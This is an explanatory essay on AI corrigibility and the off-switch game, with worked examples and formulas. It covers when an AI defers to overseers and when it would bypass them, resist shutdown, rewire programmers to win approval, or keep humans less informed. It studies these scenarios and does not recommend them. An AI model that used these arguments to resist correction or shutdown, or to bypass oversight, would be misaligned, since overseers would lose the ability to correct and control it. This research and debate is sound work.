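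Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* applies the same reasoning to the hope that a paperclip maximiser would keep people around for their advice. People have varied experience and might make useful suggestions, so sparing them would bring some paperclips. But a sufficiently powerful maximiser could get more by taking human brains apart, archiving their contents, and simulating a much larger variety of advisers. According to Arbital, for any considerate policy that yields some paperclips, an inconsiderate one yields more, and the maximiser will keep looking until it finds it. This claim is about agents with a vast range of options, whereas a factory agent of modest abilities may have no better source of information about its steel than the supervisor.

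### The Maverick Nanny

In 2012 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. The machine would understand people's protests and go ahead anyway. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argued that no such machine could be both coherent and highly intelligent.

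Loosemore argued that the machine must know its reasoning can go wrong, because its abstract concepts have vague boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and it often has to cut its searches short for lack of resources. The programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is a case of its reasoning going wrong. The scenario works only if the machine disregards this, which for Loosemore means that somebody has built a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" into it. The machine then contains a contradiction, because it knows it is fallible but has to act as though it weren't. He expected it to notice this and redesign itself so that many weak constraints, including its makers' stated intentions, shaped each decision.

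In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, Loosemore also argues that a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence about the dopamine drip has probably always ignored inconvenient evidence. He asks how such a machine could have become superintelligent.

The main reply, in the forum thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, is that nobody had assumed the doctrine. The Nanny listens to the protests, updates its beliefs, and correctly concludes that its programmers regard its goal as a mistake. This doesn't change what it does, because it was built to make people happy, not to do what the programmers want. Another participant suggested "goal infallibility" as a better name for what Loosemore was attacking. If the Nanny's goal is to bring human brains into a certain chemical state, it will take advice on the chemistry, but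 remarks about true happiness or human rights have no bearing on that goal.

Loosemore answered that sticking to the literal goal in the face of such evidence is what he meant by the doctrine, and that Omohundro had accepted the description in conversation. A critic thought he had conflated a machine that does something foolish because it believes it is right with one that recognises the foolishness but is compelled to go ahead anyway. Loosemore said he had always meant something close to the second. He also granted that certain planning mechanisms would produce the behaviour in the scenario, but he wasn't worried about them because he thought they would behave too erratically to become dangerous.

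The reply succeeds for a maximiser as defined here. A utility function isn't a belief, so evidence that its designers regret it doesn't refute it. The Nanny knows it can make mistakes, so it has a reason to double-check whether the drip will produce the intended brain chemistry. That gives it no reason to ask whether the chemistry is worth producing, unless some further goal makes the question matter. The argument from competence fails for a similar reason. The Nanny can predict the protests accurately, so its indifference to them needn't lead to errors in chemistry or engineering.

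Loosemore is more convincing about which machines people are likely to build. Like critics of the chocolate bar example, he argued that a sensible design would interpret its instructions using everything it knows, so it would treat protests as evidence about what "happy" meant. Today's language models are much closer to this than to the logic-based planners he criticised.

The two sides also disagreed about safeguards. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI required to satisfy its programmers about its code might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore objected that an AI required to check with its programmers before acting would have to check before rewiring them. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency overrides every other directive. They seem to have had different designs in mind. A rule against acting without prior approval does forbid the rewiring. But if the AI maximises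 approval, rewiring the programmers is one way to get a lot of it, and the AI doesn't have to override any directive to do so.

### Are strong AI systems maximisers of this kind?

The argument assumes an agent with a single utility function over states of the world and a wide choice of actions. The usual reason for expecting advanced AI to be like this is that agents of any other kind can lose resources for nothing, like the one that paid pennies to swap an option away and back. Markets and evolution remove only the weaknesses that rivals currently exploit, but Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for all of its weaknesses and remove as many as its resources allow.

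Bales argues that this reasoning fails as a proof. Nobody has shown that an agent faces a guaranteed loss if it breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's third condition, the one about tiny chances of extreme outcomes. Company boards survive in highly competitive markets even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Inconsistent preferences do no harm until somebody exploits them, and perfectly consistent ones give no protection against fraud or threats. Consistency also takes computing power that a developer could use to improve, say, a system's understanding of finance. Bales concludes that the pressure is real but partial, and that it may push AI systems towards behaving like maximisers, especially in situations that they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk.

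Even a successful proof would not establish the argument about overseers, because, as Bales also notes, any behaviour can be modelled as maximising some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses AI researcher Rohin Shah's example of a creature that just twitches. A perfectly obedient machine can also be modelled this way, with a utility of 1 if it has done what its overseer said and 0 otherwise. For that machine, listening to its overseer maximises its utility. The argument therefore applies only to agents whose utility depends on something that a correction would reduce, such as the number of bolts, and not all utility maximisers are like this. AI Impacts maintains that the pressure towards consistency still favours systems with goals.

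A narrow set of options can also keep the argument from having any practical effect. Omohundro's talk describes a chess robot that resists being switched off because it can't win games while off. Real chess programs play far better than any person but don't resist, because they choose only among legal moves. In terms of the off-switch game, such a program has no option to bypass the human, however much utility it would give up to do so. If its utility depends only on the position on the board, it also loses nothing by being unplugged between games. But the protection weakens as developers give systems broader tasks and more ways to act. Soares and colleagues note that it is easy to make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. The problem arises when the agent can consider disabling the button or talking people out of pressing it, and they think it unwise to rely on a system that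 would resist if it could.

An agent can have preferences about how it acts as well as about what results. A trading system could value profit but value never making an illegal trade much more, and it would then be consistent in refusing a profitable crime. A strong enough preference against bypassing an overseer would work the same way. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that such motives don't have to resemble human virtue, so long as they produce safe behaviour in every dangerous situation the AI actually meets. It concedes that an AI that also has some long-term goals might still find a plan that technically satisfies these preferences but bypasses the overseer.

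*AI agents have contextual utility functions* questions whether an AI agent has one fixed utility function. It argues that such agents value different things in different contexts, start out biased against single-minded behaviour, and are difficult to train into it. If so, there may be no single function by which the agent scores every future, including those in which people have corrected it. The argument that listening to overseers lowers utility could still apply within one context. For example, an agent halfway through a long programming task might treat finishing it as its goal for now. It would then have a reason to avoid interruption until the task was done, but not to protect that goal afterwards.

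## How uncertainty about the goal can make deference worthwhile

The argument that heeding an overseer lowers utility assumes that the agent has a fixed goal, such as making as many steel screws as possible, which objections can't change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop this assumption in the main version of their off-switch game. Their robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what those preferences are. It has a reason to let the human stop it because the human's decision is evidence about the robot's own goal.

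### The game

The robot has the same three moves as before, but U is now the action's value to the human. The robot and the human receive the same payoffs because the robot's utility is the human's utility.

| Robot's move | If the human would allow the action | If the human would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Proposes and waits | U | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human can't write down her utility function for the robot, but she can recognise whether a particular proposal is good for her.

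The overseer in the previous section decided at random. A rational human instead allows the action if U is zero or more and stops it if U is negative.

### Why deferring to a rational human never loses

By proposing and waiting, the robot gets U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Its incentive to defer is therefore

Δ = E[max{U, 0}] − max{E[U], 0}

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs about U. The first term is the value of deferring and the second is the value of the better of the other two moves. To show that Δ is never negative, it is enough to compare deferring with each of them.

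- Acting at once gives a different result only when U is negative. Deferring then replaces a loss with 0, so its advantage is the probability that the action is bad times the average loss if it is.
- Switching off gives a different result only when U is positive. Deferring then replaces 0 with a gain, so its advantage is the probability that the action is good times the average gain if it is.

Neither advantage can be negative, and Δ is the smaller of the two. If the robot thinks the action might be good or might be bad, both advantages are above zero, so deferring is strictly the best move. This is true even if the robot is 99% sure the action is good, although Δ may then be very small.

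Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to Good's theorem on free information. The comparison works because this human never gives an order the robot would have reason to disobey. Once the robot hears "stop", it can infer that U is negative, so it would stop even if it were free to carry on.

Suppose instead that the robot is certain that U = u, and that the human allows such an action with probability π(u). Then Δ = π(u) × u − max{u, 0}, which is −(1 − π(u)) × u for a good action and π(u) × u for a bad one. (The paper prints these two cases the wrong way round.) Neither can be positive, and they are zero only if the human is sure to decide correctly. The robot has nothing to learn by asking, and any chance of a human mistake gives it a reason not to ask.

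### Booking a hotel

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) gives a numerical example. A robot called Robbie could book an expensive hotel for its owner, Harriet, but doesn't know how much she would like it at that price. Robbie treats every value to her from −40 to 60 as equally likely. The average is 10, so booking at once has an expected value of 10, while dropping the idea is worth 0.

If Robbie asks first, there is a 60% chance that the hotel is worth having and Harriet says yes. Its value in that case lies between 0 and 60, with an average of 30. There is a 40% chance that she says no, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, and Δ is 8.

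Neth changes the range to −10 to 90, which makes Robbie 90% sure that Harriet would like the hotel. Booking at once is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Robbie should still ask, but gains only 0.5 from asking.

| Value to Harriet | Book at once | Drop the idea | Ask first | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −60 to 40 | −10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

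In the last row, the robot leans against booking. It would drop the idea if it couldn't ask, so asking lets it book the hotel in the 40% of cases in which Harriet would like it. Δ is the same as in the first row because the two ranges are mirror images. In both, the robot's best guess has a 40% chance of being wrong, by 20 on average.

### A price for asking

Because Harriet's time is valuable, Russell suggests adding a penalty for interrupting her, so that Robbie asks only if Δ exceeds the penalty. Robbie then asks if the penalty is below 8 in the first row, or below 0.5 in the second. With a penalty of 2, it asks in the first case but books without asking in the second. One in ten of those unasked bookings is a hotel Harriet would have refused, and each of these loses her 5 on average.

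Robbie accepts that risk on Harriet's behalf because interrupting her would cause 2 units of annoyance every time, which outweighs a one-in-ten chance of losing 5. Russell remarks that if Harriet is really grumpy about interruptions, she shouldn't be too surprised when Robbie occasionally does something she dislikes.

The value to Robbie of asking, Δ, falls quickly as the worst case improves. If the range is 100 wide and its lower end is −b, with b no more than 50, then Δ is b²/200, so halving the worst possible loss cuts Δ to a quarter. If asking lowers utility by 2, Robbie stops asking once it is sure that the hotel can't be worse than −20.

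### People who make mistakes

So far Harriet has always known what is good for her and acted on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who errs at random, mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how erratic she is. As β approaches zero she becomes perfectly rational, and when it is very large she might as well toss a coin. With β at 20, she allows an action worth 60 about 95% of the time and an action worth 20 about 73% of the time.

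Suppose that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Then

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, or how much the chance of permission rises for each extra unit of U, and E[π′] is its average over the robot's beliefs. C is a correction, in which the human overrides the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the human corrects the robot by pressing the off switch. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so the human corrects it by letting it go ahead. Pr(C) is the probability of a correction, and |μ| is the absolute value of μ.

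The formula follows from a property of the normal distribution, E[U × π(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. The left side is the value of deferring. Δ is that value minus the value of the robot's best other move, which is μ if μ is positive and 0 otherwise. If μ is positive, the terms in μ add up to −μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that the human stops the action. Otherwise, the only term in μ is μE[π], where E[π] is the probability that she allows it. Both expressions equal −|μ|Pr(C).

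The term |μ|Pr(C) is the robot's expected loss if corrections came at random. The term σ²E[π′] is its gain from corrections being more likely when they are needed. The robot defers if the gain is larger than the loss. The table gives Δ for σ = 30 and three kinds of human.

| Robot's average estimate of U | Rational human | Erratic human (β = 20) | Human who tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6 | 3.6 | −5 |
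| 40 | 1.3 | −2.3 | −20 |

A robot defers to the erratic human if its estimate averages 10, but goes ahead without her if its estimate averages 40. The right-hand column shows the case of the random overseer from the previous section, with p equal to one half.

For this kind of human, E[π′] equals E[π(1 − π)]/β. It is small if she is very erratic. It is also small if she is so predictable that the robot already knows what she will say, because π is then close to 0 or 1. If people were on average more likely to allow actions that were worse for them, E[π′] would be negative, and deferring would never be the robot's best option.

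Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the failure of deference with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain that it should drive there safely, so σ is small. The toddler could hardly understand a fault in the driving, let alone respond to it sensibly, so β is large. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child an off switch. Russell uses a similar case, with a naughty two-year-old on a freeway, and thinks the car is right to refuse to switch off.

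The refusal is correct because the car is right about both the route and the child. The formula contains only the robot's own estimates of μ, σ and β, so a factory robot that wrongly judged a competent supervisor to be as erratic as a toddler would bypass her too.

### Five numbers that settle the choice

Beliefs about an action needn't follow a bell curve, and people don't all err in the same pattern. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, replaced both assumptions. They treat a fallible human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences, and so picks the worse option whenever those are in force. The robot's choice then depends on five statistics:

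- p, the probability that the action is good
- g, the average gain if it is good
- l, the average loss if it is bad
- r, the probability that the human decides correctly when the action is good
- s, the probability that she decides correctly when it is bad.

Switching off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth pg − (1 − p)l. Deferring is worth

prg − (1 − p)(1 − s)l

because the action goes ahead either when it is good and the human rightly allows it, or when it is bad and she wrongly allows it. (In the theorem as printed, the last term has the probability that she is right about a bad action where it should have the probability that she is wrong.) Deferring therefore beats acting at once when

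(1 − p)sl > p(1 − r)g

The left side is the loss the human prevents by stopping bad actions, and the right side is the gain she gives up by stopping good ones.

The two kinds of mistake can have very different effects. In Russell's first example, p is 0.6, g is 30 and l is 20. If Harriet turns down half the hotels she would have liked but never accepts a bad one, asking is worth 9, and Robbie does better by booking without asking. If she accepts every good hotel and half the bad ones, asking is worth 14, and Robbie asks. A robot that knew only how often Harriet made mistakes couldn't tell these cases apart.

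Wängberg and colleagues present the result as covering any belief and any pattern of irrationality, which seems slightly too strong. Multiplying r by g assumes that Harriet is as likely to misjudge a wonderful hotel as a barely acceptable one, but the erratic human in the previous formula mostly misjudges the barely acceptable ones. If Harriet errs in the same way, the good hotels she turns down are worth less than the average good hotel, and the bad ones she stops are worse than the average bad one. The five numbers therefore understate what the robot gains by deferring to her.

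### How unsure should designers make the robot?

Since Δ grows with σ, a robot that is as unsure as possible would readily let people stop it, but it would have little idea what to propose.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this with the case of a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows how preferences vary among customers, perhaps from market research, and each customer can give the robot a noisy indication of what the action is worth to her. The designer could make the robot more uncertain by programming it to treat these indications as noisier than they are. In their simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Beyond that point, extra uncertainty kept raising Δ but lowered the robot's value to the customer.

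The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. An example with invented figures illustrates this. One hotel in a town suits Harriet and is worth 50 to her, and each of the others is worth −25. She has dropped a hint that has an 80% chance of pointing to the right one. Robbie can propose one hotel, which she will accept only if it suits her.

A robot that weighs the hint correctly proposes the hotel the hint points to. Asking is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 and booking at once is worth 35, so Δ is 5. A robot that treats the hint as worthless picks a hotel at random.

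| Robot | Value when it asks | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the hint | 40 | 5 |
| Ignores it, two hotels in town | 25 | 12.5 |
| Ignores it, five hotels in town | 10 | 10 |

With two hotels, the designer gives up 15 units of value to raise Δ by 7.5, but with five, the designer gives up 30 to raise it by only 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that incentives for oversight will probably be harder to create as an AI system's decisions become more complex. They advise designers to represent the uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

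That advice is hard to follow because the designer has to judge how much uncertainty the evidence justifies before anyone has seen how the robot performs, and an error in either direction causes problems. A designer who fears an uncorrectable robot more than a useless one could reasonably err towards too much uncertainty, at least while the robot has few options.

### The reply to the argument about lost utility

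According to the argument in the previous section, heeding a correction can't raise expected utility because it means giving up the action with the highest expected utility. In the off-switch game, the robot still maximises expected utility using its current utility function, but the correction changes which action scores highest. Before Harriet says no, booking is worth 10 to Robbie. After she says no, Robbie knows that the hotel is worth somewhere between −40 and 0 to her, with an average of −20, so dropping it is now the best option by Robbie's own standard.

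The same reasoning applies to corrections to the agent's goal. In the previous section's example, the factory agent would make 100,000 threaded pieces of steel if left alone, but only 20,000 of them could hold a load. If its programmers corrected it, it would make 70,000 sound bolts.

Now suppose the agent's target is to make as many as possible of whichever pieces the programmers meant. It is 90% sure they meant threaded pieces, and it expects them to change its instructions only if they meant something else. If it blocks any change, it expects 0.9 × 100,000 + 0.1 × 20,000 = 92,000. If it leaves the decision to them, it expects 0.9 × 100,000 + 0.1 × 70,000 = 97,000, which is 5,000 more. An agent with the same beliefs whose target is simply threaded steel would expect to lose 3,000 by leaving the decision to them, because its output would drop from 100,000 to 70,000 in one case out of ten.

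Both agents have the same beliefs about steel and the programmers, but only the first agent's goal depends on what the programmers meant. Its utility function stays the same throughout, so it has no need to protect that function from the programmers. Their decision only determines which kind of bolt the function rewards.

Uncertainty about the goal makes deference worthwhile only if the agent can learn more about that goal. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, points out that an agent that can never learn more can replace all the possible objectives with their weighted average and maximise that. The factory agent would then count each threaded piece as 0.9 of a unit, plus another 0.1 if it can hold a load, and it would defend this combined goal as strongly as any other fixed goal. The replacement is invalid if more evidence can arrive, because an agent that had settled on the average would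 have no use for the evidence.

A veto is only one form of evidence about the goal. Russell's book describes a game in which Harriet wants paperclips and staples. One paperclip and one staple are together worth $1 to her, but Robbie doesn't know how the dollar divides between them. Harriet moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

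Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But Robbie would take this as a sign that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total of $50.60. If she makes one of each, Robbie makes 50 of each, and the total is $51. She therefore gives up 10 cents at the start to show that she is nearly indifferent. In the equilibrium of this game, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 44.6 and 55.4 cents to her, and Robbie then does what it would have done if it had known the exact value.

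According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent's incentive to defer depends on both its uncertainty about the overseer's preferences and its expectation that she will choose well by them. The incentive can weaken or disappear if her replies reach the agent garbled, if the agent has finished learning what she wants, or if it knows something she doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), for instance, an AI that observes everything the human observes has no incentive to defer.

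The robot in the game wants what the human wants because the game is defined that way. An agent that wants threaded steel for its own sake can still get less of what it wants by heeding its programmers, however unsure it is about their wishes. The game therefore gives designers a reason to build an agent that wants what they want, but it doesn't show how to build one or how to tell whether they have succeeded. Uncertainty about the goal is also only one possible source of deference, since the perfectly obedient machine of the previous section would defer without any doubts.

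## When the overseer's signal is too noisy, too narrow or already known

An agent that is trying to serve a human may still ignore her if her replies are misleading, if it knows something she doesn't, or if it has finished learning about her. Ignoring her may be what she would want, depending mostly on how accurate the agent's beliefs about her are.

### Replies that may mislead

In the hotel example, Robbie could assume that Harriet's reply matched what she wanted. Neth drops this assumption. A bad line might turn a "yes" into a "no", and Harriet might lie, deceive herself or answer strategically. Suppose Robbie gets the wrong answer with probability e, whatever Harriet really wants, and follows the answer he gets.

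If Robbie thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her, the good cases contribute 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 to its expected utility and the bad ones 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. Asking keeps the good cases unless the reply is wrong, and lets in the bad ones only if it is wrong, so it is worth

(1 − e) × 40.5 − e × 0.5 = 40.5 − 41e

Booking at once is worth 40, so Robbie should ask only if the error rate e is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. With a range of −40 to 60, the good cases contribute 18 and the bad ones −8. Asking is then worth 18 − 26e and booking is worth 10, so Robbie should ask if e is below about 31%.

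In general, if the good cases contribute G to the expected value of booking and the bad ones −B, with G the larger, the limit on Harriet's error rate is B/(G + B). This shrinks towards zero as Robbie becomes surer that the hotel is a good idea. So unless Harriet's replies are perfectly reliable, Robbie will book without asking when confident enough.

Good's theorem still holds, because Robbie loses nothing by hearing a reply that it is free to ignore. If the reply is wrong 2% of the time, always obeying it is worth 39.68, while hearing it and then choosing is worth 40, the same as not asking. After a "no", Robbie would be 84% sure that Harriet disliked the hotel. It would still book, because on average she would lose only 5 if she disliked it and would gain 45 if she didn't.

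This is the right choice on average by Harriet's own standards if Robbie's beliefs are accurate, but it can be a bad mistake if they aren't. Suppose the error rate is 5% and the accurate range is −40 to 60, but the designers gave Robbie a range of −10 to 90. Robbie values asking at 38.45 and booking at 40, so it books. On the accurate range, asking is worth 16.7 and booking only 10. Neth objects that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right goal, but once replies can mislead, designers have to specify the right starting beliefs, which is presumably just as hard.

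Designers could try to make Robbie certain that people never send misleading signals. Neth doubts this would work, because an AI system needs to understand human psychology accurately for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

Neth worries most about decisions that nobody can reverse. He borrows an example from Russell, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. An AI that was confident in the plan and slightly doubtful about people's replies might go ahead without asking. This is more likely if the AI's beliefs leave out the worst outcomes. If Robbie gave even a 1% chance to a hotel that would lose Harriet 1,000, and otherwise kept the range of −10 to 90, it would tolerate an error rate of about 21% instead of 1.2%.

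### What the agent knows and the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* studies a version where the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. They still share a payoff, the human is rational, and asking the human doesn't reduce that payoff.

Its main example is an assistant that has obtained some code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case, and not running it has a value of 0.

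| Computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The overall average is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which the user allows only on version 2.0.

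So the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time, and she is better off for it. She would choose this arrangement herself, even though in one case in four the assistant runs code that she would have stopped if she had known what it was. A request for permission gives her too little information. If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, she could allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer.

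An agent can defer less as the human learns more, as a variant of the example shows. The variant has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

| Computer | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the user can see only whether her version number starts with 1 or 2. The best policy is for the assistant to ask about both types of code and for her to refuse if the number starts with 1, which gives an average payoff of 1. With type A code, her refusal gives up a gain of 1 on version 1.0 but prevents a loss of 2 on version 1.1, so asking is worthwhile.

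Now suppose she can see the full version number. She should agree when the version is 1.1, because type B code is worth 3 there. Asking about type A code would then no longer prevent the loss of 2, but it would still give up the gain of 1 on version 1.0. So the assistant does better to run type A code without asking and to ask only about type B. The average rises to 1.33, and it asks half as often.

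Giving the agent less information can also reduce deference. In an invented example, an agent has one of three equally likely jobs. The first is always worth 4. The others are equally likely to be worth 2 or −2, depending on a fact that only the human can see. She can't see which job the agent has. An agent that can tell the jobs apart does the first at once and asks about the other two, averaging 2. If it can't tell the first job from the second, it does best to go ahead with both and ask only about the third. The average drops to 1.67, and the agent asks half as often.

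More information never lowers the best payoff the AI and its overseer can achieve together. It gives them new ways to choose which cases to act in, and the best of these may require the AI to ask more or less often. The same is true of communication. In one construction, making one extra message available to the AI changes it from always asking to hardly ever asking.

These results assume that the human considers what she can infer from the AI's decision to ask. If she doesn't, knowing more can leave her worse off, and the AI may then have an incentive to keep her less informed. The shared payoff may also omit part of what she cares about, so the policy that maximises it isn't always the one she would want. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the finding as directly relevant to overseeing systems more capable than their overseers.

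### An agent that can finish learning

Yudkowsky calls another obstacle the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that wants to give people what they want and has three equally likely theories of what that is: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and when a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, it concludes that blue was wrong.

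Suppose making the right product is worth 100 and making the wrong one is worth 0. The AI can guess between the two remaining theories, which is worth 50 on average, or it can let the programmer switch it off, after which people will pursue what they want without it. If it expects them to achieve something worth 60, it prefers being switched off to guessing. With more theories left, a guess would be worth less, so uncertainty seems to make the AI accept shutdown.

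But the AI can also resist, find out which theory is right and then act on it. If finding out uses up 5 units, resisting is worth 95, so the AI resists. More theories don't change the comparison unless they make learning much harder. The AI would accept shutdown only if it expected people to achieve more without it than it could achieve after learning everything it can. The estimate of 60 may be too low, because people could repair the AI and restart it. The AI can resist before it learns which theory is right, because it can already foresee that it will find out.

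The proof that an uncertain robot defers doesn't cover robots that can learn about the goal from other sources. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source in their game. With others available, the robot might disable its switch, learn from them and then decide. In a mild version of this, Robbie can check Harriet's past bookings. If the bookings reveal her preferences perfectly, checking is worth 18, as much as asking, and doesn't interrupt her.

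Harriet wouldn't object to that. An agent that has learned exactly what people want serves them by ignoring a mistaken order to stop. The AI researcher Rohin Shah described such a system as aligned but not corrigible, meaning that it does what people want but doesn't let them correct it. If the agent has learned the wrong thing, its resistance is a mistake that people have no way to correct.

Russell, who helped to develop the off-switch game, replied to Astral Codex Ten that the AI would start with broad beliefs about what people want and narrow them gradually. Meanwhile it would choose cautious actions, ask permission and keep observing. Staying on to observe is also an action that people might object to, for instance if the AI is blocking a railway line, so it would have a reason to ask permission for that too, unless it was certain of their answer. Russell saw no problem with the AI staying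 on if doing so is guaranteed to be harmless.

He also thought the example relied on absurd starting beliefs. An AI becomes certain of something terrible only if its designers gave the truth zero probability, here by ruling out everything except coloured paperclips and staples. If they ruled out the truth but kept a possibility that would give people 99.9% of what they could have had, people would probably still do far better than they would on their own.

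Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when further evidence is worth less than the effort of getting it, which happens well before the AI is certain. It then acts on the average of the remaining theories. He expected this average to be far from human values under any learning rule that people know how to state. A perfect rule would produce an AI that did what people want, but that AI still wouldn't let them switch it off or edit the rule.

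Astral Codex Ten seems right to suggest that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence can correct. If the AI's starting beliefs include the truth and it reads human behaviour correctly, it can still learn something from a programmer's alarm, even late in its learning, and Russell's argument works. Otherwise it can explain the alarm away. Neither side showed how likely that failure is for an AI that anyone would build.

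### Uncertainty or expected information

Yudkowsky's reply implies that uncertainty isn't enough to make an agent cautious. michaelcohen (2023) makes this point directly in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, with an argument Russell also gives about agents that have nothing more to learn. The post proposes that safety researchers think about expected information gain instead of utility uncertainty. Expected information gain is how far the agent expects its beliefs about its utility function to move over a given number of steps, and it equals the mutual information between the utility function and what the agent will observe in those steps.

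Shah agreed, but questioned the post's further claim that the expected gain falls to zero "pretty fast", since the theorem it cited concerns only the limit. michaelcohen conceded that the theorem doesn't give a speed, but believed that the total gain over all time is finite. If so, the agent needs a good but not perfect grasp of what people want by the time learning tails off. Shah's example was a household robot that cleans regularly but never works out the best schedule.

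Whether an agent defers depends on whether the overseer's information could change its choice, and whether deferring is the best way to get that information. Expected information gain is a better guide to this than uncertainty, but an imperfect one. Suppose Harriet's reply has a 2% error rate and Robbie's range is −10 to 90. Her reply removes about 80% of Robbie's uncertainty, measured by entropy, about whether she would like the hotel, but he books it whether she says yes or no.

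Having more to learn can even be a reason to refuse a shutdown. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds. In the first round, the robot proposes an action and the human tells it to switch off. The robot infers that the action is bad, but she might like another one. If that second action has a 50% chance of being worth 1 per round, staying on to propose it is worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, while switching off is worth 0. So the robot stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and then proposes the second action.

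This is the right choice if the human only meant to reject the first action. The robot can't tell whether she did, because she has only two possible replies. Freedman and Gleave restore deference by letting her say "wait", which rejects the action but leaves the robot on. If she says "off" when she could have said "wait", the robot has no reason to think that staying on would help her.

Longer games also make her replies less reliable, since people find a plan with many steps hard to judge. The robot can ask about one small step at a time, but then it has to ask constantly, for example before picking up each mug. Freedman and Gleave note that the robots in their examples usually fail by pausing or seeking more information, and rarely by going ahead with something the human has just rejected.

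### When the agent is wrong about people

An agent with a mistaken model of human preferences can fail much more seriously. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a single wrong sign causes such a failure. An AI chooses between a safe path, worth 1 to the human, and a risky path, worth 2 − 52θ. Here θ represents her preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. Only she knows θ, but she can advise the AI, and an AI with the correct formula follows her advice.

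In one case out of ten, a programming error has changed the formula to 2 + 52θ. The faulty AI thinks that the risky path is worth either 2 or 54, so it prefers that path whatever θ is. It is as uncertain about θ as the working AI and reads her advice just as accurately, but the advice makes no difference to what it does. Even with the best possible advice, using the AI is worth

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × (−50) = −1.05

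on average. The last term is the 5% of cases in which the AI is faulty and θ is 1. The human would do better not to use the AI at all.

Giving the overseer a chance to order a shutdown partway along the risky path doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey. The faulty AI expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping, so it ignores the order. She would consider this a mistake, but the AI can't discover it by reasoning more carefully, because every calculation it makes uses the wrong formula.

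Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved their results for an agent whose beliefs about the human are correct given its evidence, so the results don't apply to this AI. Carey argues that such errors are realistic because no system can reason about every possible goal, so designers will use approximations. An error in the starting beliefs can do the same damage as an error in the formula.

Shah found this a more persuasive objection to relying on uncertainty than fully updated deference. He added that an agent needs a rule for interpreting behaviour as evidence about preferences, and that nothing in the world determines which rule is right. Gleave, commenting on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, gave the example of an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. If the person asks for chocolate, the AI may conclude that they have a bias against admitting to such a plain taste.

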